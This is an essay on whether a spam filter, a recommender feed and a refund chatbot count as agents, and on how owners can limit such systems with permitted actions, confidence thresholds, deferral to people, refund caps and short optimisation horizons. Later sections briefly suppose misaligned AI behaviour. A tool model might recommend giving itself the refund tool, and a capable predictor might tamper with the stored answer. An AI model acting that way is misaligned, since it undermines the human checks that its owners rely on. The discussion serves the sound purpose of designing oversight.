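For these three systems, the dispute over whether they count as agents is about words. People who disagree about whether the chatbot has only the shop's goals or has made them its own would still predict the same refund for the same customer. Their predictions would differ if the chatbot might resist a change to its goals, for example by applying the old refund policy after the shop had replaced it with a more generous one.

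### Levels of abstraction

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) proposed three conditions for being an agent, none of which refers to goals. An agent must be interactive, meaning that it responds to a stimulus by changing state; autonomous, meaning that it can change state without a stimulus; and adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes. Floridi and Sanders apply all three conditions at a level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer has chosen to describe the system.

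Their use of "autonomous" differs from both earlier meanings. A filter that sorts all mail without human approval is independent of supervision, but it isn't autonomous in their sense if it changes only when a message arrives.

The table applies the conditions to a mailbox whose provider retrains the filter and deletes spam after a month. The owner observes messages, folders and their own clicks. The engineer also observes the clock, other users' clicks and the filter's parameters.

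| Condition | At the owner's level | At the engineer's level |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive | Yes: a message arrives and goes to a folder | Yes: the same |
| Autonomous | Yes: old spam disappears although nothing has happened | No: a timer triggers the deletion |
| Adaptable | Yes: newsletters that used to reach the inbox now go to spam | No: a fixed procedure computes new parameters from new clicks |
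| Agent? | Yes | No |

Both answers are correct at their own level, but the owner would probably give the engineer's answer after learning about the timer and the retraining. Here, calling the filter an agent partly reflects what the owner doesn't know. The label is still a reasonable warning that the filter may do things the owner can't predict from the inbox.

A frozen spam filter without a list of trusted senders isn't adaptable at either level. A feed counts as an agent at the reader's level, since it offers different posts after the reader has been away for a week and can respond differently to the same clicks after retraining. A chatbot that waits for customers to write isn't autonomous at the customer's level. It could be if it had a scheduler, because it might then message a customer about a late delivery without being prompted.

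Floridi and Sanders also call an agent morally good if all its actions respect a chosen threshold, and evil if any action violates it. *Webbot*, an online text about programs that filter email, similarly calls a filter "faulty (evil)" if it blocks wanted messages or lets unwanted ones through. By that standard every real spam filter is evil, but the word does not imply bad intention, since Floridi and Sanders allow for moral agents that have no mental states and bear no responsibility.

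### When beliefs and goals help to predict a system

In *The Intentional Stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked whether it is useful to treat a system as having beliefs and desires. As Abel and colleagues explain, he distinguished this intentional stance from the physical stance, which considers what the system is made of, and the design stance, which considers how it is built to work. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) regard both the causal test and Orseau and colleagues' comparison of goals with rules as attempts to formalise Dennett's approach.

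Attributing beliefs and goals to a spam filter adds little to predictions of what it will do. A naive Bayes filter combines evidence from individual words, so a spammer can get an advertisement for a free prize past it by adding enough innocent words such as "agenda". Someone who knows how the filter works would expect this, while someone who thinks of it as wanting to keep advertisements out of the inbox might expect it to catch the message.

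The feed is harder to classify. In the true-crime example, an observer who assumes that the feed's goal is the highest payoff will predict a true-crime share of 0.5. That prediction is right if the learner accounts for its own influence, but ordinary retraining settles at 0.375, which an observer who knows the design can calculate. Whether it is useful to attribute a goal to the feed therefore depends on how the platform trains it, and an assessor can test the two descriptions by comparing their predictions with the actual share.

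For the refund chatbot, the intentional stance is hard to avoid, because nobody can work out its next message by hand from its parameters. If we assume that it is trying to process a return under the shop's policy, we can predict that it will ask for an email address, look up the order and check whether the order has arrived. Attributing beliefs to it also helps us predict what it will do. If the database wrongly lists an order as undelivered, the chatbot will probably refuse the return, as an employee with the same false belief would. But the stance can make the chatbot seem more capable than it is. A careful employee would have told the customer that exchanging the keyboard would use up the order's only exchange, but in the test by Yao and colleagues the chatbot made the exchange without warning them.

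The usefulness of the stance also depends on who is predicting. An engineer with the model's parameters and enough computing power could reproduce the chatbot's replies without attributing any beliefs to it. The customer can't do this, so the two could disagree about whether the same chatbot is an agent.

### Frame-dependence

Abel and colleagues generalise this observation. They argue that whether a system is an agent always depends on a reference frame, a set of commitments the observer makes before judging the system. Each of the four conditions for agency requires such a frame.

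To judge whether a system is an individual, an observer has to choose where its boundary lies. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. In a learning program that contains a neural network, the boundary might enclose the whole network or only its last few layers. This choice can even affect which policy is best for the program.

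To judge whether a system is the source of its actions, the observer chooses which variables to include in a causal model. Abel and colleagues rely here on Kenton and colleagues, who acknowledge that their method finds agents only relative to that choice.

An observer attributing goals to a system needs some way to exclude trivial ones. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°", and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. A mathematical result from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, also shows that behaviour alone can't identify a system's goal. If every outcome has a reward of zero, all actions are equally good, so a zero reward is consistent with any behaviour.

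Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes the observer decides to count. A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, so it is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof for later work. An obvious objection to the part about boundaries is that a new boundary may simply pick out a different system. Weighing a car with and without its trailer gives two results, but the car's weight does not depend on the observer. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the other three conditions would still depend on a frame.

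The argument about goals is weaker than it first appears. A zero reward is consistent with everything the chatbot does, but unlike the goal of processing a return, it doesn't help anyone predict what the chatbot will do next. The observer chooses to prefer goals that predict behaviour, so Abel and colleagues are right that this preference belongs to a frame. But they call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is too strong when one frame leads to successful predictions and another to none.

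### Redrawing the filter's boundary

Whether a spam filter counts as adaptive can depend on which parts an observer includes in the system. A frozen classifier always responds to the same message in the same way, but a system that also includes the mailbox, or the mailbox and retraining, can change its response. An observer who requires such a change for adaptation would say that the two larger systems adapt and the classifier doesn't, without any change to the code.

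The verdicts are compatible because they describe different things. The classifier will give a newsletter the same score on Friday as on Monday, but the mailbox may put it in a different folder because of the user's clicks. Similarly, a passenger walking forward through a train may be moving at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the track. Physics provides a rule for converting one speed into the other. Abel and colleagues have no such general rule for agency, but someone who knows what each boundary encloses can usually work out how the filter's verdicts are related.

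Some boundaries suit a given purpose better than others. A programmer who wants to know why a message scored 0.993 needs to examine only the classifier. A user who wonders whether moving one newsletter will help needs a boundary that includes the mailbox, and a company that wants to rely on last year's test results must include retraining. Abel and colleagues mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle for choosing a frame, but they don't settle the question. An assessor will usually choose the frame based on what the owner needs to predict.

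The verdict becomes arbitrary if someone chooses the frame to get a particular answer. A vendor could do this by counting retraining as part of the filter only in advertisements. Writing down the frame before giving the verdict makes this harder.

### Definitions with a threshold

A rule or benchmark for "agents" needs a way to determine which systems it covers, and current usage of the word offers little help. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) compares several definitions. The AI company Anthropic uses the word for systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools. The technology news site VentureBeat has used it for software that can reason and perform specific business tasks with generative AI. Neither definition covers a spam filter built without a language model, regardless of how the filter behaves.

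Bent proposes three minimum requirements for an agent that don't depend on the technology. An agent must have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment. It must pursue goals through multi-step planning and adjust those goals to circumstances, so optimising a fixed target isn't enough. And it must keep track of the state of its environment from one interaction to the next. Systems that meet all three requirements are then graded on five dimensions: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, coherence over time, learning, and autonomy.

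By these requirements, basic classifiers are not agents, because they only turn inputs into outputs. This description fits a classifier that reports a probability. A filter that moves messages has a lasting effect on the mailbox, but it doesn't plan, so it isn't an agent either.

Bent treats recommenders as a borderline case. One may qualify if it keeps a record of each user, clearly pursues a goal and has a meaningful effect through its interactions with users. Many fall short because they mainly match statistical patterns. X's feed uses a record of each user's activity and can change whom people follow, but it scores posts without planning a sequence of them, so it probably doesn't qualify. A recommender that selects posts to get more clicks next month, even if that means fewer today, is more likely to qualify.

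Bent excludes simple chatbots but says that a language model with tools may qualify as an agent, depending on how developers have built it. The refund chatbot changes orders and works through several steps. It keeps track of state "between interactions" if an interaction is a single message, but not if it is a whole conversation, because it forgets the order number when the conversation ends.

Bent's examples suggest that the threshold is hard to apply consistently. Learning isn't one of the three requirements, yet Bent excludes static expert systems partly because they don't learn. A robot vacuum cleaner that can't improve with experience still counts as an agent. Bent also uses a document classifier to illustrate the lowest grade of learning, although basic classifiers aren't supposed to receive grades.

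Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, sets a different threshold. This theoretical paper, from September 2026, requires five elements, each at least partly present:

- perception of the situation
- standing intent, or commitments that last beyond the moment
- appraisal of how much the situation matters
- selection among permitted actions
- feedback that leads to revision

A chatbot without memory fails on appraisal. It may refuse a harmful request or ask what the customer means, but Ferreira doesn't count this as appraisal if it depends only on the current input, which includes the conversation so far. The chatbot would also have to draw on something else, such as a remembered commitment or an estimate of an action's effects, and weigh how much the situation matters instead of applying a fixed rule.

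Adding memory and tools to a chatbot makes it an agent only if they affect its judgement, for example by leading it to raise an earlier problem again or to consider the effects of a tool call before making it. Ferreira scores nine general features of agency, each as absent, partial or full. A chatbot without memory gets 33% of the possible score, and one that uses memory and tools in this way gets 39%. The difference is half a point for appraisal, but it changes the verdict. Ferreira recommends flagging such close cases and, where useful, reporting the alternative verdict.

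The shop's refund chatbot is another close case. It has tools but no memory of earlier conversations, so its status depends mainly on whether it considers the consequences of a return or exchange. When a customer wants to return one item and exchange another, it may work out that either one would rule out the other, and ask which matters more. It apparently didn't do this in the keyboard case. The same software could therefore show some appraisal in one conversation and none in another.

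In one of Ferreira's examples, which is close to a spam filter, a program flags a message because its sender is on a list of important people and the calendar shows a meeting. The program uses stored information but only checks a fixed condition, so this isn't appraisal. The same seems true of a spam filter with a list of trusted senders. A feed may come closer to appraisal because it combines a user's history with graded estimates of how that user will respond to each post, although it is debatable whether the platform's weights amount to standing intent. A feed that fails Bent's conditions might therefore meet Ferreira's.

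### Agency as a matter of degree

Chan and colleagues identify four characteristics that increase a system's agency, particularly in combination. They define each as a matter of degree and set no threshold above which a system counts as an agent. The grades in this table are approximate.

| Characteristic | Spam filter | Recommender feed | Refund chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification: achieving a goal without instructions on how | Medium: it learned which words matter, but its one task is fixed | High: nobody specifies which posts suit which reader | High: the policy gives rules, but not every step |
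| Directness of impact: affecting the world without a human in between | High: it moves mail without asking | Medium: it picks the posts, but its wider effects depend on readers | Medium: it changes orders, but should first ask the customer |
| Goal-directedness: acting as if designed or trained for a measurable objective | High: correct sorting of labelled mail | High: a weighted score | Medium: it works towards a permitted outcome, with no single score to maximise |
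| Long-term planning: making decisions that depend on one another, or predicting far ahead | None: it judges each message separately | Low, unless training rewards later engagement | Medium: one step can rule out another |

The filter gets a higher grade than the chatbot in two rows of the table, but it still seems the least like an agent because it has one fixed task and plans nothing. This is presumably why Chan and colleagues emphasise combinations of characteristics. They don't say how to weigh the characteristics against one another, so the table doesn't give an overall ranking.

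Chan and colleagues also distinguish agency from autonomy, which in their scheme corresponds most closely to directness of impact. Many factory robots operate for long periods without a human operator, but they stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. Chan and colleagues call these robots autonomous but say that they "do not have agency". On a graded view, it would be more consistent to say they have very little. Spam filters are similar, except that their mistakes can affect people outside the mailbox, such as an employer whose job offer goes unanswered.

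Grades are more useful than a yes-or-no label for predicting behaviour. If a platform starts training its feed to maximise engagement over a year instead of a day, the feed's grade for long-term planning rises, and the owner should expect it to influence users' preferences more. If the feed already counted as an agent, its label would stay the same. A rule does need a cut-off, but the cut-off can refer directly to the relevant ability. For example, a shop could require extra checks for any software that can change an order without an employee's approval, without deciding whether that software is an agent.

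### The case that only people are agents

Some researchers reject the idea that machines can be agents. Chan and colleagues cite Johnson and Verdicchio, who claim that designers control how their computational artefacts behave. On this view, X's engineers and managers act through the feed, and the shop acts through its chatbot, much as a person acts through a letter.

Leufer, whose work Chan and colleagues also discuss, calls AI agency a myth that hides what people do. If a shop tells a customer that "the chatbot declined your refund", the customer may not think of the manager who wrote the refund policy. Such language can also hide the workers who labelled the training data and make a system seem to have developed without human intervention.

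Chan and colleagues share these concerns but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that designers don't fully control systems that learn, even when nothing has malfunctioned. The audit of political email supports their argument. Gmail sent far more Republican than Democratic mail to spam, yet Iqbal and colleagues had no reason to think Google had set out to influence the election. Probably nobody chose that result, although people chose the training method and decided to use the filter.

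They mainly reply that people who rule out machine agency in advance won't notice when they hand over their own agency to a machine. Before the shop had a chatbot, an employee decided whether each return met the policy. A manager who sees the chatbot as a tool for applying the policy may not realise that a language model now interprets it and no employee checks the result. An assessor can look for such changes by listing each decision the system makes and asking who used to make it.

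Attributing everything to the designers can also be dangerous. Chan and colleagues cite research by Robinette and others in which people in emergencies followed robots into further danger. In their explanation, people attributed the robots' agency to designers they assumed were capable and responsible. A customer might trust a chatbot's wrong advice for the same reason, assuming that somebody at the company has checked it.

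Recognising a system as an agent doesn't excuse the people behind it. Chan and colleagues compare them to employers, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a response to Floridi and Sanders, raises the harder question of whether a program that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible. None of the three systems is close to that level of autonomy. A feed that retrains nightly changes its own parameters, but only because engineers set up the retraining and let it continue.

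The claim that only people are agents may mean that only people can bear responsibility. Chan and colleagues agree with that, so the remaining dispute is about how to use the word "agent". The claim may instead mean that designers control everything a system does. That implies designers could have predicted the results, and the Gmail audit is evidence against this.

### Verdicts on the three systems

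The verdicts below are for a frozen filter that moves mail and has no list of trusted senders, a feed like X's with regular retraining, and a refund chatbot that has tools but no memory between conversations. The last column shows what someone who rejected the verdicts would dispute. "Expectations" means the two sides would predict different behaviour.

| Position | Spam filter | Feed | Refund chatbot | What is in dispute |
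|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Yes: it senses and acts | Yes: the same | Yes: the same | Words: stricter definitions don't deny that it senses and acts |
| Causal test | No: it ignores changed effects | Yes, if retraining is part of it | Yes, within a conversation | Expectations: whether it will adapt when the effects of its actions change |
| Barandiaran and colleagues, if norms must be the system's own | No: users set the standard | No: the platform chose the weights | No: the shop wrote the policy | Words, unless the system might defend a goal against its owner |
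| Floridi and Sanders, at the user's level | No: its rules never change | Yes: it changes unprompted, and so do its rules | No: it waits for the customer | Words, once both sides know about timers and retraining |
| Dennett | No: a rule predicts it better | Depends on the training | Yes: goals and beliefs predict many of its steps | Expectations: a goal and a rule can predict different outputs |
| Bent | No: it plans nothing | Probably not: it scores posts without planning a sequence | Probably: it changes orders in several steps | Expectations about planning; words about what counts as an interaction |
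| Ferreira | No: it doesn't weigh what matters | Possibly: it weighs likely responses using the user's history | Only if it weighs what its actions would cause | Expectations: whether it will consider the consequences before acting |
| Chan and colleagues | To a low degree: one fixed task and no planning | To a higher degree, especially if it plans ahead | To a higher degree: it chooses steps that depend on one another | Expectations, for each characteristic; words, for any overall ranking |
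| Only people are agents | No: its makers and users act through it | No: the platform acts through it | No: the shop acts through it | Words about responsibility; expectations about how far designers control the results |

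## Setting limits on what the system may do

A shop can limit what its refund chatbot does without deciding whether the chatbot is an agent. The shop mainly needs to know what the chatbot's errors could cost and how much useful work each limit would prevent.

### Kinds of limit

| Limit | How it works | What it costs | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | The software offers the system only certain tools | Staff handle cases that need any other tool | Two permitted actions combine into a forbidden one |
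| Permitted domain | The system handles only certain people, records or topics | It turns away reasonable requests just outside the domain | The boundary exists only in the instructions, and the model ignores it |
| Required confidence | The system acts only above a set probability | It leaves more cases alone that needed action | The probabilities are wrong, or somebody learns how to lower them |
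| Size and rate | The software caps each action, or the total per hour or day | Customers wait at busy times | Many small actions add up, each of them under the cap |
| Reversibility | The system takes only actions that people can undo, or delays the others | Storage and waiting | Nobody notices the error before the time for undoing it runs out |
| Memory and planning horizon | The software deletes notes, or training counts only early results | The system repeats questions and ignores slow harm | Information survives elsewhere, such as in a list of followed accounts |
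| Approval by a person | The system waits for a yes | Staff time and delay | The person says yes without checking |

The harm that permitted actions can do in combination is easy to overlook. A chatbot without a refund tool can't send anyone money, but if it can change a delivery address and resend a lost parcel, it can give away goods. An assessor should therefore check what the tools can do together as well as one at a time.

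How well a limit holds also depends on where the owner puts it. The model can exceed a maximum refund that is only in the system prompt, but not one enforced in the refund tool's code. A maximum set at the payment company holds even if the shop's own code has a bug.

### How sure a spam filter should be

An owner can calculate the required confidence from the costs of the two possible errors. Suppose that a false positive costs 99 and a missed spam message costs 1, and let p be the probability that a message is spam. Delivering the message is a mistake only if it is spam, so delivery costs p on average. Moving it to the spam folder is a mistake only if it is wanted, so this costs 99(1 − p). Filtering is the cheaper choice when

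99(1 − p) < p, which means p > 99/(99 + 1) = 0.99

In general, the threshold is the harm from a false positive divided by the sum of that harm and the harm from a missed spam message. The formula can also be used to find the ratio of harms that a threshold implies. The 99.9% threshold that Sahami and colleagues used makes sense if a false positive is 999 times as bad as a missed spam message, and Graham's 90% if it is 9 times as bad. An owner who finds the implied ratio absurd should change the threshold.

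Limits affect one another through the weight given to each kind of error. If the filter keeps suspected spam for a month in a folder that the owner checks every week, a false positive usually delays a message instead of losing it. Its weight might fall from 99 to 9, which lowers the threshold to 0.9. Making the action reversible therefore lets the filter act more often.

A third option is to ask a person. Suppose that asking has a loss of 0.5 and the person always answers correctly. Asking then has a lower expected loss than delivering when p is above 0.5, and a lower expected loss than filtering when 99(1 − p) is above 0.5, or p is below about 0.995. The system should therefore deliver messages with p below 0.5, filter those with p above about 0.995 and ask about the rest. The table applies this rule to the message about a free prize and a meeting from the naive Bayes example, and to some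 variations.

| Message | Probability of spam | Cost of delivering | Cost of filtering | Cost of asking | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the word "meeting" | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.13 | 0.5 | Filter |
| Original | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.66 | 0.5 | Ask |
| With "agenda" added | 0.94 | 0.94 | 6.2 | 0.5 | Ask |
| With two such words added | 0.60 | 0.60 | 39.6 | 0.5 | Ask |
| With three such words added | 0.13 | 0.13 | 86 | 0.5 | Deliver |

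Without the option of asking, one added word would have been enough to get the spam delivered. With it, the spammer needs three.

Asking for a review is worthwhile only if the loss it adds is small enough. Without a review, the expected loss is highest for a message with a probability of exactly 0.99, where delivering and filtering each have an expected loss of 0.99. At any other probability, one of them has an expected loss below 0.99. A review that adds a loss of 0.99 or more is therefore never the best choice. If it adds a loss of 0.9, it is the best choice only for probabilities between 0.9 and about 0.991.

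This is a serious restriction for a home mailbox. Answering a question about a message takes the owner roughly as long as seeing and deleting spam, so a review is nearly as burdensome as a missed message. Reviews make more sense in a company where one employee checks everybody's mail and a missed phishing message could expose the payroll. If a missed message counts as a loss of 50, for example, a review can be worthwhile as long as it counts as a loss below 99 × 50/149, or about 33.

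All of this assumes that the filter's probabilities are right, and naive Bayes tends to exaggerate them. However, the owner needs them to be accurate only near the thresholds. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. About 1 in 200 of the messages that score close to 0.995 should turn out to be wanted, and checking this takes thousands of sorted messages with scores in that range.

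### Chow's rule and learning to defer

Researchers call the choice not to answer a reject option, and Chow worked out the best rule for it in 1970. In the simplest version, either error has a loss of 1 and rejecting has a loss of c. The classifier should reject a case if the probability of spam is between c and 1 − c, so with c = 0.2 it rejects everything from 0.2 to 0.8. The spam example has a lopsided range because its two errors have different losses. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a rule that covers both situations, which is to reject whenever the expected loss from answering is at least the loss from rejecting.

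The cost of asking a person can vary from case to case, as it does in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). A reviewer may recognise an advertisement in a second but need ten minutes for a supplier's contract, so the filter should ask about contracts less readily. Owners often can't put a number on the costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) replaces them with limits on how often the classifier may decline to decide. A shop whose staff can check 100 cases a day could send them the 100 where a mistake seems most likely.

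Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every case sent to the reviewer. Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, also accounts for how accurate the reviewer is on each kind of case. Suppose that a filter misjudges 10% of Finnish messages and 3% of invoices, while the reviewer, who reads no Finnish, misjudges 30% of the Finnish messages and 0.5% of the invoices. A rule based only on the filter's confidence would send the reviewer the Finnish messages first. If the penalty for a review is small and the errors are equally serious, a system that has learned when to defer would keep the Finnish messages and send the invoices.

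*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), on when ranking systems should abstain, draws the same distinction. Abstaining well depends on how the system's confidence relates to the quality of its interventions, whereas deferring well depends on how its errors compare with the expert's. Comparing errors requires records of the expert's decisions on similar cases, which go out of date as the expert changes. A reviewer may learn some Finnish, for example, or be tired by Friday afternoon. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses this problem.

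Deferral also divides authority completely between the model and the person. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes the model as abstaining in the deferred cases and bypassing the person in all the others. The alternative is for the person to decide every case, while the system's designers choose what support to give, including when to show the model's information. This suits a shop that handles a few large refunds a day, but it would defeat the purpose of a spam filter, because the inbox's owner would have to look at every message.

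### Limits for the refund chatbot

The same arithmetic sets the largest refund the chatbot should issue alone. Suppose that 3% of the refunds it grants are mistakes and that each mistake loses the full amount. Suppose also that an employee's check costs $3 and always catches the mistake. A check is then worth its cost when 3% of the refund is more than $3, so an employee should approve any refund above $100. The $54.04 refund for Mei Davis's water bottle has an expected loss of $1.62, so the chatbot can issue it without a check.

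Suppose also that the shop refunds up to $8,000 on an ordinary day. It could set these limits:

| Limit | Loss it caps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| $100 for each refund without approval | One mistaken refund loses at most $100 | The chatbot repeats the mistake |
| $10,000 a day for all such refunds | One day's mistakes lose at most $10,000 | Nobody looks for a week, and the loss reaches $70,000 |
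| An employee approves anything above either limit | A larger refund loses money only if the employee also misses the error | Requests pile up, and the employee hurries |
| Payment waits two days, and staff can cancel it | An error that staff find in time costs only their time | Staff don't find it, while honest customers wait for their money |

The limit on each refund does little by itself, because a customer who wants $300 can ask for three refunds of $100. The software should add up refunds by order and by customer and compare the totals with the limit. People who discover the limit will aim just below it. The error rate for refunds of $95 may then be well above 3%, and the shop would have to recalculate.

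The daily total has to cover all conversations combined. If the software checks the remaining amount for 50 conversations at the same moment and finds $100 left each time, it could overspend by $4,900. To prevent this, it should reserve the money before it confirms a refund. The total can also run out and stop the service for everyone, and somebody could cause this on purpose. Requests above the total should therefore go to an employee instead of being refused.

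These limits don't cap what a customer loses when the chatbot wrongly refuses a refund. When it tells a customer that a valid return is against the policy, it calls no tool and spends nothing, so no limit on refunds applies. A shop that tightens its limits and tracks only the money it pays out may conclude that the chatbot has improved when it is only refusing more people.

### One kind of action, shown to millions

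A system limited to a few permitted actions can still have large effects. A recommender feed has essentially one action, showing a ranked list, and no single list has much effect. Suppose a feed has 10 million readers and moves each one's opinion on some issue by 0.1 standard deviations, about the size of the effect that Gauthier and colleagues found on X. If opinions follow a bell curve and readers start evenly divided, about 4% of them, or 400,000 people, end up on the other side of the issue, though hardly any of them would notice a change in their feed.

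Advice can also have large effects when many people follow it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by the writer Gwern, gives the example of Google Maps and Waze. These apps only suggest routes, but so many drivers follow the suggestions that the apps change the traffic and may produce Braess's paradox, in which adding a road slows everyone down.

In a standard example, 4,000 drivers choose between two routes each morning. Each route has a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. If the drivers split evenly, each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then an app finds a short lane that connects the two narrow roads. A narrow road never takes more than 40 minutes, even with every driver on it, so the app correctly recommends the two narrow roads as each driver's fastest choice. Once everyone follows the advice,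 each trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, and a driver who goes back to an old route needs 40 + 45 = 85.

An assessor who checked a navigation app's suggestions one by one would find them all correct but miss their combined effect. The owner of a navigation app or a feed therefore needs to limit the total effect, for example by capping how many people receive a new version in its first week or how much of the feed one topic can take up.

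In the true-crime feed, the learner that accounts for its influence on users set a share of 0.5, which raised their interest from 0.3 to 0.4. With the share capped at 0.4, it can raise interest only to 0.38, and the platform's payoff falls by 4%, from 0.075 to 0.072. Ordinary retraining settles at a share of 0.375, so the cap does not affect it. The cap works even if nobody knows which kind of learner the platform has, but it does not limit topics that nobody thought to cap.

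### Limits on what the system optimises

An owner can also restrict what training rewards, usually by rewarding only immediate results so that the system learns to pursue nothing beyond them. *Open Problems in Myopia*, which the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger co-wrote, illustrates the appeal with the example of a system that imitates people. If the system gives no weight to the future, it will never imitate badly now to make its later task easier.

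Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, argued in *Partial Agency* (2019) that ordinary supervised training already has much the same effect. Suppose a network predicts how one user after another will respond, and a slightly worse first prediction would make the second user easier to predict. If this added 0.1 to the first error and cut the second by 0.5, the total error would fall by 0.4. Training still wouldn't reinforce the worse first prediction, because it adjusts the network for each prediction separately. It weakens whatever produced the worse first prediction and attributes the lower second error to the parts of the network that made the second prediction, whether or not they had anything to do with the first.

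A system can still learn the trick by chance, if the same parts of the network happen to incur the initial loss and benefit from the later gain. Demski thinks this is fragile, because other parts can benefit without incurring the loss, and they will tend to replace the parts that do incur it. Reinforcement learning lacks this protection because it explicitly tracks an action's later benefits.

Demski uses the term partial agency for a system that optimises through some channels of influence and ignores others. People want a predictor to work this way, improving its accuracy by changing its predictions rather than the world. Demski had long assumed that a general pressure towards full agency would overcome such restrictions, but in the post he tentatively suggests that learning produces partial agents by default because it depends on repeated episodes with feedback after each. He calls these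 ideas "very rough intuitions". Experiments by Krueger and colleagues give them some support, since ordinary learners almost always ignored the incentive to change later data.

Even so, a recommender with a short horizon may have incentives to influence its users, because some influence increases clicks immediately. Suppose that 10% of users would click on a gardening video, and 4% would click on a video about a health scare if it had a plain title. An alarming title worries users enough to raise the 4% to 12%. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will show the health scare video with the alarming title.

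In the comments on Demski's post, Wei Dai raised a more exotic version of this problem, in which a very capable system optimising only for the present question might reduce its error by tampering with the stored answer. Demski agreed, and concluded that myopia may be a weaker condition than optimising in one direction only. A recommender can affect the outcome it predicts with far less capability, because showing an item is part of what causes the click.

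The horizon may also be longer than the owner thinks, for example if the platform chooses between versions of its feed by comparing engagement over a month, or gives a large weight to whether a user follows an author. And users can change even when the system has no incentive to change them, as in the true-crime feed with ordinary retraining.

A short horizon also has a drawback, because the system then does not account for slow harm such as boredom. Carroll and colleagues tested a penalty on preference shifts. It directly limits the system's effect on users, but the platform has to estimate that effect first.

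### Whether limits last

Owners can remove the limits they set on a system, and they have a reason to whenever a limit costs them money. The writers who have argued about this longest were mostly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most of what people can, but their examples are often narrow systems.

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the simple option of limiting software to advice and leaving people to act on it. His argument, reproduced in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, compares two programs that both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data. One, a tool, then summarises the calculation for a person, with the likely consequences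 and the alternatives, while the other, an agent, carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software could run as a tool, because programmers can usually separate the calculation from the execution.

A refund chatbot in tool mode would keep the same model and policy. It would write "return the bottle, refund $54.04 to the credit card" and give its reasons, and an employee would click a button to issue the refund.

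Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power over their rivals. He replied that such developers would be knowingly ignoring the conventional wisdom about safety, and that the remedy was to stop them with security measures. He also expected people to relax some limits for good reasons. For example, they could drop particular steps of human review once experience had shown that the software's proposals for collecting data were sound.

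Gwern argued that tools would lose out to agents, partly because people are slow. If a human check takes half the time of a process, speeding up everything else can at most double the overall speed. Suppose a chatbot prepares a refund in one minute and an employee takes three to check it. Making the chatbot instant would cut the total from four minutes to three, while removing the employee would cut it to one. As the software gets faster, the check makes up more of the delay, so people are more tempted to drop it.

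People who work with a system may also stop improving its results. Gwern describes a form of chess in which humans and programs play as teams. At first the humans chose most of the moves, but by around 2007 teams increasingly won because a human on the opposing team had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to investigate. In principle an agent can't do worse than a tool, since it can always decline to act. Gwern adds that this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, which a shop's chatbot may not have. Many of Gwern's examples are also actions inside the software, such as choosing which training examples to study. A shop can allow all of these and still withhold the refund tool, so the economic argument is the better reason to expect that systems will get more permission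 to act outside the software.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might itself recommend being allowed to act. The tool is one of its owner's resources, so if someone asks it for the best plan using all of them, that plan may be to let the tool act. This can't happen with a spam filter, because it produces no plans. But if a manager asks a language model how to reduce the cost of refunds, the model could easily suggest giving itself the refund tool.

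In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepts that agents are useful but treats them as one kind of service among many. He argues that developers can achieve very broad abilities by combining components that each have bounded goals and a bounded set of actions, so they don't need a single agent with open-ended goals.

Drexler also suggests a way to reduce the work of human checks. Supervising one isolated system may be intolerable if a person must advise it in every unfamiliar situation, but systems that pool their experience need advice on each situation only once. Suppose that returns come in 500 unusual varieties. A shop whose chatbot learned alone would have to answer questions about all 500. If 1,000 shops shared a system, they would answer 500 questions between them, and at least half the shops would never have to answer one. This works only if the shops have similar policies.

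For systems that give advice, Drexler separates training for good results from training for acceptance. A recommender could learn to predict how much people will value a video if they watch it, without being rewarded for getting them to watch. The health-scare video would lose its advantage, because its title attracts clicks but doesn't make the video better. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems with "perversely appealing messages". He also warns that bounded services could develop agent-like behaviour when people connect them, and that there is no sharp boundary between agents and other systems.

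Recent history partly supports both Gwern and Drexler. Companies now let chatbots issue refunds that an employee would once have approved, as Gwern's economic argument predicts. Gwern also cites YouTube, which loosened a limit on its recommender's time horizon when it replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method. But a refund chatbot with a few tools and a spending limit is the kind of bounded service Drexler had in mind.

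Operators probably feel the most pressure to remove limits that have drawbacks every day. Human approval delays every refund it covers, and a short horizon may reduce a platform's engagement on every visit. A daily limit of $10,000 has almost no effect until something goes wrong, so the shop has little reason to remove it.

### The case against full autonomy

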